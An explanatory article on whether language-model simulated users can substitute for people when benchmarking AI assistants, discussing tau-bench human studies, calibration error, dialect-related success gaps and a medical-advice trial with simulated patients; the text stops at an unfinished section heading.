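# Can language models stand in for humans when evaluating AI assistants?

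## What is a simulated user, and what would make it a valid substitute for a person?

A simulated user, or simulator, is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulated users to test assistants on tasks that take several exchanges, such as changing a flight, returning a parcel or getting a phone back online. The assistant being tested, which many papers call the agent, is normally a language model too, so the test runs a conversation between two programs and produces a score. Most of these tests belong to benchmarks, standard collections of tasks that developers use to compare assistants.

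Developers read the score as a forecast of how the assistant would do with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Simulation* that earlier work on such benchmarks had not checked this forecast against real users. They ran part of one benchmark with people in four countries. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 tasks of the same benchmark with 451 people.

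### Why developers replaced people with models

The simplest way to test a language model is to give it a fixed list of questions and compare its answers with a key. This doesn't work when the assistant has to hold a conversation, because the user's second message depends on how the assistant responded to the first. Suppose a tester replays a recorded chat in which the customer wrote "the blue one" in reply to a question about colour. A new assistant that asks for the order number instead will still get "the blue one" as its answer. *GCDF1* (Coca, Tseng and Byrne, 2021) notes that tests built on recorded dialogue cover only the cases in the recordings and cannot measure whether a system can sustain a conversation over many turns.

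People can supply the missing replies, but this takes time and money. Seshadri and colleagues expected each participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks. At that pace, one pass through 165 tasks would take 24 to 28 hours of participants' time, and a developer who then changes the assistant has to start again. When a model played the user in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), both sides of the conversation together cost about 15 cents per task, or roughly $40 for one run through the benchmark's three sets of tasks.

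The other attraction of simulated users is that they can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts, which a person can't do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that both human studies used, relies on this for a measure called pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in every one of k attempts at the same task. An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 41% chance of four successes in a row. Newer benchmarks also use simulated users. *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers several service industries, runs without a person and uses fixed data and tools so that other groups can reproduce the results. The simulated user's wording can still vary from run to run, even though the task and database stay fixed.

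### One shopping task, step by step

τ-bench (the first character is the Greek letter tau) contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one of the retail tasks a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat that arrived in the same order. It runs like this:

1. The simulated user receives a private instruction with the customer's identity and wishes. The assistant never sees it and has to find out what the customer wants by talking.
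2. The assistant receives the shop's policy and a set of tools, which are functions that look things up in a database of customers, products and orders, or change it.
3. The simulated user opens with a request. Under the policy the assistant must first establish who the customer is, by email address or by name and zip code. It then looks up the order and the available versions of each product, lists the details of the exchange, and waits for an explicit yes before it changes anything.
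4. The assistant calls the exchange tool. Here the policy contains a trap. Only a delivered order qualifies for an exchange, and the first exchange changes the order's status, so both items have to go into a single call. The run that Yao and colleagues print in full fails on this rule.
5. When the conversation is over, a program compares the database with the one correct end state that the benchmark's makers wrote down in advance. It also searches the assistant's messages for any information that the customer was supposed to receive. The task counts as a success only if both checks pass.

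The simulated user isn't questioned at the end and doesn't grade the assistant, but its behavior can still decide the result. If it names both items in its first message, the assistant will probably put them into one call. A real customer might arrange the keyboard exchange first and remember the thermostat only afterwards, when the order is closed to further exchanges. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators front-load, meaning that they give information in their first messages that people usually reveal later or only when asked.

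τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, gave the simulated user tools of its own. In its new telecom tasks the customer holds a mock phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on and off, and the assistant has to talk the customer through the repair. Barres and colleagues could therefore measure how much difficulty the conversation itself adds. They gave the assistant a written summary of the problem and control of every tool, with no user present, and compared the results with the normal set-up. Having to guide a user cost OpenAI's GPT-4.1 18 points of success and its o4-mini 25 points. A test without a user would have missed all of that.

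Annotators also read conversations and marked the simulated user's errors. The error rate was 40% in retail and 16% in telecom, where the phone's state limits what the simulator can plausibly report. Errors that made the task impossible to complete made up 12 percentage points of the retail rate and 6 of the telecom rate. The errors were mostly failures to follow the script. One instruction in the script is to reveal information gradually and wait for the assistant to ask for it, and a simulator could follow that instruction perfectly and still not behave like a real customer.

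### Two jobs and two ways to build a simulator

In τ-bench the simulated user only talks with the assistant. Elsewhere, simulators also rate the assistant, and Zhou and colleagues treat the two roles separately. After each conversation, they asked their human participants whether the task had succeeded, how efficient the exchange was, how much effort the answers took, and whether they would use the assistant again. They then collected the same kind of ratings from language models. A language model that scores a conversation or its result is an LLM judge, whether or not it also played the user.

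A model's skill at rating assistants as people do is weak evidence that it can also talk like a person. Of the 16 simulators in the main results of Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's but had the communication style furthest from theirs. If a benchmark uses one model for both jobs, the model can do either one badly, and a single final score will not show which.

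Simulators also differ in how developers make them. A prompted simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user, as in τ-bench and τ²-bench. A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on messages from real users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment or a person will respond to an assistant, cites a large example by Naous and colleagues, who flipped the roles in 384,000 existing human conversations so that the model learned to write the user's side. Fine-tuning is appealing because assistant models learn to be helpful, which is not usually a customer's goal. It is still unclear which kind gives better test results, and a prompted model got the highest overall score in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

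### What counts as valid

Simulated users are older than language models. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone booking services, began building them in the mid-1990s because collections of recorded dialogue were far too small to learn from and tests with people were slow and costly, as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical user that chose its next act based only on the system's last act. Because it had no memory of a goal, it could ask to fly from New York to New York. Later simulators had an explicit goal. Agenda-based simulators, which store what the user needs and plans to do next, spread to research on search and recommendation. There, too, the motive was practical, and Bernard (2024), in *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate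 Conversational Information Access Agents*, cites the expense of user studies and the difficulty of reproducing them. Methods for testing simulators developed more slowly. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young reported in 2005 that no established criteria existed. Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, listed eight properties that a good measure should have and found no measure with all of them. They distinguished resemblance to human dialogue from the ability to predict how a system performs with real users, and warned that a measure of how well a simulator predicts scores can give high marks to one whose dialogues are unrealistic.

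That distinction still holds, and it gives the first two of three standards for a valid simulator. For all three, researchers need a human reference, meaning human conversations, outcomes or ratings to compare with the simulated ones.

Behavioural fidelity is how closely a simulator's messages and actions resemble those of people. Zhou and colleagues measure features such as politeness, information per turn and reactions to the assistant's errors. For each feature they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

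similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people used 20 polite words per thousand and the simulator used 60, the similarity would be 50 out of 100. Because the values describe whole groups, a simulator that is always moderately polite could match a population in which half the people are curt and half are effusive, without resembling any of them.

Outcome calibration is how closely an assistant's success and failure with simulated users match those with people on the same tasks. Seshadri and colleagues sort tasks into levels of difficulty and compute a calibration error:

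calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Sorting by difficulty matters because errors at different levels can cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose an assistant succeeds with people on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and with simulated users on 70% and 50%. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the overall rate is 60% for both groups, but the calibration error is 20 points.

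Ranking agreement is how closely a ranking of assistants based on tests with simulated users matches one based on tests with people. Bernard describes a related test that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a simulator talks to several variants of one assistant and researchers compare the resulting ranking with the one they expected.

A simulator can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the following invented example, three assistants attempt the same tasks with people and with two simulators, P and Q.

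| Assistant | Success with people | With simulator P | With simulator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 68% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Simulator P writes long, courteous messages that give every detail at the start, unlike a real customer. It overstates each assistant's success rate by 20 points but still ranks the three correctly. Simulator Q writes short, mistyped messages that match the human averages well, and its success rates are off by less than five points on average, but it wrongly ranks B first. This could happen simply because B tends to guess when it should ask, and Q accepts wrong guesses that people would catch. Such exchanges may be too rare to change the averages researchers use to judge fidelity.

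### Levels and contrasts

The example also separates two things that people want from a benchmark. A level is one score, such as A's 70%. A contrast is the difference between two scores, such as A's lead of 10 points over B. Write H for an assistant's score with people, S for its score with a simulator, and e for the simulator's error on that assistant, so that S = H + e. The contrast between A and B is then

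S(A) − S(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The contrast is correct whenever the two errors are equal, however large they are. P is wrong by 20 points on both assistants, so its 10-point lead for A is correct. Q's error depends on the assistant. It is −2 points on A and +12 on B, which turns A's 10-point lead into a 4-point deficit.

A simulator that is too easy on every assistant may not raise all their scores equally, because scores can't exceed 100%. If it adds 20 points to an assistant at 70%, it can add at most 10 to one at 90%, so gaps between assistants shrink near the top of the scale.

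Whether the level or the contrast matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many customers will still need a member of staff needs an accurate level, so P would mislead it badly. P would work well for a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant, because that choice depends on the contrast. Ranking agreement is a weaker requirement than an accurate contrast, since it depends only on which assistant is ahead. A simulator could shrink a 10-point lead to one point without changing the order. On 165 tasks, though, a one-point lead is less than two tasks, and the next run could easily reverse it.

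## Do assistants succeed as often with simulated users as with people?

On τ-bench, assistants usually succeed more often with simulated users. Two research groups replaced the simulator with people and kept the assistant and the automatic scoring the same. Seshadri and colleagues measured 45.2% success with people in the United States and 50.0% with a simulator on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Each group tested people with only one assistant, so these results don't show whether simulators accurately measure differences between assistants. The size of the gap between people and simulators depends a lot on the task, the simulator and the people, and some of it comes from how the researchers measured it.

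### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues wanted equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, but τ-bench doesn't label its tasks by difficulty. So they ran each retail task five times, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both the assistant and the user. They then grouped the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and drew three tasks from each level. In a task the assistant failed in all five runs, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants the 1,000 ml one from another recent order instead. The tasks it always completed include one where the customer wants the cheapest desk lamp available and asks how much money they will get back.

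About 40 people took part in each of nine groups. Six groups were American, with White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) each divided into three age bands. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 members. The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did two tasks from the three harder levels and two from the three easier levels, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The researchers removed names and hints about personality from the scripts given to both the people and the simulator. They told participants to pursue every request in the script, invent nothing, and otherwise write as they normally would.

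The simulator's 50.0% follows from the choice of tasks, since three tasks at each of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% average out to 50%. Against that, 45.2% with US participants looks like a small miss. The calibration error, which averages the size of the gap across the levels of difficulty, is much larger, at 15.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues found the largest gaps at two levels. Tasks that never succeeded with the simulator succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Tasks that succeeded in three of five simulated runs, or 60%, succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. For these two levels alone, with equal weights, the error is

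½ × |30.8 − 0| + ½ × |39.0 − 60| = 15.4 + 10.5 = 25.9 points

Without the absolute values, the two errors would mostly cancel and leave 4.9 points.

For the other four levels, the published averages imply that the assistant succeeded about 50% of the time with people and 60% with the simulator. This assumes that all six levels carry equal weight, which the design makes roughly true. The absolute errors at those four levels also average about 10 points, so nearly all of them must run in the same direction. The assistant therefore did better with people only on the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and on the rest it did worse or at best about equally well.

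### How much of the error is regression to the mean?

That exception is suspicious because a task that fails five times in a row is not necessarily impossible. If its true chance of success is 20%, it will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Such a task would sometimes succeed if it were run again, even with the same simulator. This is regression to the mean, in which things picked for an extreme result on a noisy test tend to look less extreme on the next one. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to score the simulator, so their calibration error must include some of this effect.

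A rough correction is to pull each level towards the average for all 115 retail tasks, which was 67.8% with GPT-4o as the simulator. How hard to pull depends on how much the tasks really differ from one another. If the average counts for as much as n extra runs, the rate to expect in fresh simulated runs is

expected rate = (n × 67.8% + 5 × observed rate) / (n + 5)

The last column below applies the same correction to all six levels. It gives the calibration error a simulator would show even if it matched people perfectly.

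| Weight of the average | Expected rate at the "0%" level | Expected rate at the "60%" level | Error of a perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 11% | 61% | 5 points |
| 2 runs | 19% | 62% | 9 points |
| 5 runs | 34% | 64% | 16 points |
| *Measured with US participants* | *31%* | *39%* | *15 points measured* |

At the hardest level, regression could explain between a third and all of the gap. It explains none of the gap at the 60% level, where correcting for it moves the simulator's expected score slightly up, away from the 39% measured with people. The finding that simulators make moderately difficult tasks too easy is therefore the better supported of the two, although it is based on only three tasks.

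Seshadri and colleagues re-ran the 18 tasks with four altered simulator prompts, one asking for less politeness and three giving the user a name and a city in India, Kenya or Nigeria. Strong regression to the mean should have raised the average success rate well above 50%, to about 59% in the table's five-run case. The four re-runs averaged about 50% (46.7%, 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8%). This favors the table's weaker corrections, though the new prompts may also have changed success rates. Part of the gap at the hardest level is therefore probably real.

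Success rates on individual tasks were much less stable than the average. With the less polite simulator, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which Seshadri and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. But five runs are too few to tell how hard a task is. Chance alone would move seven or eight of the tasks, even if the first five runs had matched every task's true success rate exactly.

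### Differences between groups of people

The same simulator score stood in for every participant, while success with people varied.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
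| – 35 to 54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American dialect groups is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained significant (p < 0.001) in a statistical model that controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with speakers of Standard American English having about 1.8 times the odds of success. The gap was 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among the oldest, which Seshadri and colleagues describe as a disadvantage that grows with age. The dialect gap among people over 55 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the evidence that AAVE speakers' success declines with age is weaker. The oldest group had only 22 people doing four tasks each, so the fall from 41.0% to 33.4% is only slightly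 larger than its standard error. The differences between countries were not significant.

It's unclear why the assistant did worse with AAVE speakers. Recruitment tied dialect to race, so the study can't separate their effects. The two groups' messages were similar in length (12 to 13 words per turn) and politeness (polite phrases in about 19% of turns). The clearest difference was in how often the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong version. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. The assistant may have misread what people wrote, or people may have asked for something other than what the script said.

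The calibration error is higher for AAVE speakers because the simulator's average is too high for them and about right for speakers of Standard American English, so the higher error is not really a second finding. The simulator averages 50.0% and AAVE speakers average 39.4%, so the calibration error for AAVE speakers must be at least 10.6 points (again with equal weights). The equivalent minimum for speakers of Standard American English is 0.6 points. Subtracting these minimums leaves about 10 points for AAVE speakers and 11 for the others, so the simulator's pattern across levels fits the two groups about equally badly.

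This also means that a company could check its simulator against a convenient sample of people, find an average within one point, and still overestimate success by 10 points for another group of customers. Telling the simulator where the user lives didn't reliably fix this. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the Kenyan version raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points and the Nigerian version made almost no difference. Even though the calibration error for Indian participants fell, the simulated average rose from 50.0% to 55.6%, further from the human average of 46.2%. Each new prompt came with five new runs and a new sorting of the tasks, so changes of this size may be partly noise.

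### Changing only the simulator

Seshadri and colleagues compared people with only one simulator, GPT-4o. They also ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators, using GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. The assistant succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of almost 9 points between the lowest and highest rates is about three times its standard error, though it is also the largest of six possible comparisons. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing the user or was trained on the benchmark's tasks.

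At least one benchmark is less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests assistants that use software tools and consult a user along the way, reports that swapping the simulator changed its two main scores by standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points, compared with about 4 for the four τ-bench simulators. A small spread makes scores more repeatable, but it doesn't show that they are right for people, because all the simulators could err in the same direction.

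### All 165 tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with people, which makes their study a much better test for shared errors. They used all of τ-bench, both airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Their 451 participants, US residents aged 18 to 80, were split into three separate batches. Each batch did every task once, for 495 conversations in total. Having three batches also let the researchers measure how much one group of people differs from another, and a simulator can hardly be expected to match people more closely than that.

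The researchers used a GPT-5 judge to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part properly and answered the survey carefully. One author checked the judge on 51 conversations. The author agreed with 34 of its 36 acceptances, but the judge rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that the author considered good. The human reference therefore leaves out careless participants and probably some careful ones whose conversations looked unusual.

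The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its 495 conversations with people, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators and as high as 77.8%, a gap equivalent to 23 of the 165 tasks. Simulators from competing developers mostly err in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulators talking more cooperatively and more completely than people do.

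The four simulators that developers had trained specially to imitate users or human conversation all fell below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models, some of them small, have trouble following a complicated script, not because they are as demanding as real customers or slightly more so. An assistant can't complete an exchange if the simulated user gets the order wrong or takes the assistant's role. At least one of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

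Ordinary prompted simulators can also make tasks too hard. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study and ran newer simulators against GPT-5.2. The success rate was 61% with people. With simulators given only the benchmark's standard prompt, it was 70% for GPT-5.4 Mini but 40% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The Llama result resembles that of the specially trained models, because Llama 3.1 8B is small and the simulated user caused over a third of its failures. The Gemini simulator caused only 9% of its failures, and most of the others came from the test environment. A low score with a simulator may therefore reflect a breakdown in the test rather than a difficult simulated user.

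Developers also can't just take a fixed number of points off every simulated score, because simulators running the same tasks with the same assistant had errors of +9 and −21 points. A developer would have to work out a correction for each simulator, and probably for each assistant too.

### How close is close enough?

The calibration errors in Zhou and colleagues' study make simulators look better than the success rates do. Zhou and colleagues used nearly the same formula as Seshadri and colleagues but sorted tasks by average success across all the simulators. One simulator's lucky or unlucky runs therefore have little effect on how a task is sorted, which removes most of the regression problem.

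The calibration error between batches of people was 8.1 points. Each batch has only one conversation per task, so chance alone would produce an error of roughly this size. Of the 31 simulators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure exactly and Gemini 2.5 Flash came within a point of it. The median simulator had an error of 12.3 points, GPT-5.1 had 17.2, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had 33.9.

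The best simulators predicted people's results about as well as a second small group of people would have. The comparison slightly favors the simulators, because Zhou and colleagues averaged several runs for many of them, which removes noise that a single batch of people still has. Picking the best of 31 after seeing the results also favors them. The choice of simulator matters, though, and a developer with no human data has no obvious way to choose. GPT-5.1 is a far stronger model than GPT-4o, but its calibration error was almost twice as large (17.2 against 9.6).

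### Where the two studies agree and differ

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 retail, three per difficulty level | All 165, retail and airline |
| People | About 340 in four countries | 451 in the United States |
| Assistant | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Simulators compared with people | 1 | 31 |
| Basis for sorting tasks | Five runs with one simulator | Average over all simulators |
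| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50.0% | Mostly above 63.6%, up to 77.8% |

In both studies, a typical general-purpose simulator overstates average success, and results depend on which model plays the user. The studies' human success rates differ by 18 points for reasons largely unrelated to simulation. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o, and Seshadri and colleagues deliberately picked more hard tasks than the benchmark normally has. Zhou and colleagues' screening may also have raised their human success rate.

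The two studies differ more on how bad the problem is. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users are unreliable proxies, based on a 15-point error that would have been smaller if they had scored the simulator on fresh runs. Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap in average success, but several of their simulators had calibration errors close to the human minimum. Their estimate of the typical error, around 12 points, deserves more weight because their study has more tasks, more simulators and a better way of sorting. However, it provides little evidence about differences between groups of people, since 89% of its participants reported English as their main language. A single calibration figure per simulator is also not enough to determine whether people do better than simulators on the hardest tasks.

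### Paid participants are stand-ins too

Participants in both studies were paid to act out a script, such as returning a water bottle they didn't really have. The same automatic check used for simulated conversations measured whether the assistant had done what the script required, though Zhou and colleagues' participants often disagreed with its results. Both studies therefore compare simulated users with people playing a role, and real customers could differ from both.

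Long before language models, researchers found that telephone systems that did well in laboratory tests did not always do well with the public. Real callers behaved differently and called under different conditions. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared recruited subjects' calls to a working bus information line with calls from real passengers.

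For τ-bench, having participants act as customers could distort the human success rate in either direction. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, matched for difficulty. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the assistant alone in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. They attributed the human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance with the instructions. Real customers can be ambiguous too, but they have no script to misread. A customer stuck with the wrong garden hose is also less likely to forget about it than a participant who just read about it in a paragraph that also covered a skateboard. To the extent that participants failed because they misread or forgot their instructions, the studies underestimate how well assistants would do with customers and exaggerate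 how over-optimistic simulators are.

Motivation distorts results in the opposite direction. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that assigning people a goal also gives them the wish to reach it. A participant told to book a flight never truly decides against flying. Real customers lose interest, change their minds or leave because the assistant is tiresome, and any of these can end a conversation that a paid participant would have finished. Simulated users are also assigned their goals, so a study can find close agreement between them and paid participants and still overestimate success with customers.

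Chen instead uses conversations in which people had something at stake, 2,790 chats between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a confirmed payment. These records capture real decisions, but they have no script or single correct end state, so they can't be used to calculate the success rate that τ-bench measures. A company with its own customer service logs could count how many customers came back with the same problem, which is closer to what it wants to know. But it would lose the controlled comparison that the two τ-bench studies relied on, because no two customers bring exactly the same task.

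## What happened when simulated patients replaced people in a medical advice trial?

The simulated patients did much better than the people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 UK adults work through short medical scenarios. Most of the participants had help from a chatbot. The researchers then repeated the exercise with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant medical condition in 60.7% of conversations, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap of over 26 percentage points is nearly twice the largest overestimate that Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench.

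Users have to do more in this task than in τ-bench, where the customer knows what they want and the assistant carries out the request. Someone with a bad headache may not know which details matter, and has to decide what to do with the advice. Bean and colleagues scored the user's own final answer, so a simulated patient's medical ability can directly raise the score.

### The trial with people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, chosen from a five-step scale that ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could point to. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what was important.

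Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant did up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. Naming one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also tested the models without users by giving them the full scenarios.

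| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a control group rate of at most about 48%. A developer who compared that rate with the simulated patients' 60.7% would wrongly conclude that chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them.

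### Where the conversations broke down

Part of the problem was that people often gave the chatbot incomplete information. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. Given the full text of the scenario, each model named one over 90% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked.

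People also failed to use correct suggestions. In at least 31% of conversations with each model, a relevant condition must have come up but the user's final answer didn't include one. With GPT-4o, for example, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This isn't entirely their fault, since a layperson has little basis for choosing from a list that is two-thirds wrong.

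The chatbots could be inconsistent too. Two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Some of the users' behavior would be hard to anticipate when writing a simulator prompt. Two people apparently trusted the chatbot because it seemed human-like or confident, and another seems to have held back information on purpose to test its suggestions.

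### The same trial with simulated patients

For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. They adapted a prompt from earlier work on simulated medical interviews to instruct GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language, keep its messages fairly short, and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then talked to the assistant and answered the same two questions as the human participants.

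The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the 56.3% that the models achieved with no user, so on average talking to a simulated patient did not make the assistants less accurate on this question. The simulation did capture some of the difficulty of naming conditions, where success fell from 94.9% with no user to 60.7% with simulated patients. That is at most 57% of the fall seen with people, and it may not have had the same causes. Part of the remaining gap between simulated patients and people could also come from the scoring, because naming more conditions raises the chance of a match. This would have favored the simulated patients if they gave longer lists than people did.

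Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The 57.3% average implies that 14 to 16 combinations always succeeded and 10 to 12 always failed. The published margin of error of ±5.6 points assumes that the 300 conversations were independent, but ten nearly identical runs provide little more evidence than one about how the simulator would do on other illnesses. Counting each combination once would give a margin of about ±18 points.

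Patients simulated by newer models are also too uniform. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. They remained less varied than real respondents even with larger models, reasoning, different prompts or published personas. The study used questionnaires rather than conversations with an assistant, but its results make it less likely that the uniformity was specific to GPT-4o.

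### What a slope near zero means

A simulator that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which illnesses people will struggle with. To test this, Bean and colleagues compared simulated and human success across the ten scenarios for each assistant and fitted a straight line:

predicted human success = a + b × simulated success

If simulated patients matched people in every scenario, the slope b would be 1 and the intercept a would be 0. If b is 0, the line is flat and predicts the same human success whether simulated patients always get a scenario right or always get it wrong.

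| Assistant | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For a benchmark, a flat line is worse than an average that is too high, because no correction helps if the scores are unrelated to results with people. Taken at face value, the slopes for conditions mean that a developer looking with the simulator for the illnesses users most often fail to recognize would do no better than choosing at random. However, the slopes compare scenarios, not assistants, so a simulator that can't identify the hard scenarios could still rank three assistants correctly.

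The slopes for the course of action are more encouraging than they look. Most of the simulated scores are 0% or 100%, so they are much more spread out than human scores are likely to be, which flattens the line. Suppose people chose correctly 55% of the time in every scenario that the simulated patients always got right, and 25% of the time in those they always got wrong. The simulator would separate the easy scenarios from the hard ones perfectly, yet the slope would be only 0.30. Bean and colleagues fairly call the simulated scores weakly predictive here, but even a weak signal might help a developer decide which scenarios to test with people first.

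### How much the limits matter

Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins are wide. For conditions, they include slopes as high as 0.33 with GPT-4o and 0.50 with Command R+. But all six margins exclude a slope of 1, which a simulator that matched people would produce.

Using just ten runs per combination is less of a problem than it seems. Noise in the simulated scores does flatten the line:

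expected slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of the simulator's true success rates across scenarios, and N is the variance due to chance. With ten runs, N is at most 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. Even if the true rates had a standard deviation of only 16 percentage points, noise would cut the slope by at most half, which isn't enough to make a strong relationship look flat.

Bean and colleagues preregistered the human trial, publishing their plan before collecting data, but added the simulations afterwards to help explain the results. They could therefore have chosen the prompt and the comparison after seeing the human results. This matters less because the gap between the simulated and human results was large.

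A more serious limit is that the simulations used only one prompt, which didn't tell the patient to forget, omit or misunderstand anything. The result is therefore good evidence against a standard way of simulating patients, but weaker evidence against simulated patients in general. GPT-4o also made the final decision in the role of a patient without medical knowledge. On its own, it could name a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so it probably judged the assistant's suggestions better than a layperson would.

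GPT-4o played every patient and was also one of the three assistants, which can distort scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the slopes for conditions were no better when the assistant was Llama 3 or Command R+. Using the same simulator throughout is still common. *IMCBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations that involve images, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 for every patient so that differences in scores come from the assistants. This is a sensible control, but any weakness in how Haiku plays patients affects every score.

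The human participants were playing a role, as on τ-bench, so the trial doesn't measure exactly how often real patients would succeed. Someone with a real headache could answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover.

### Would newer assistants do better?

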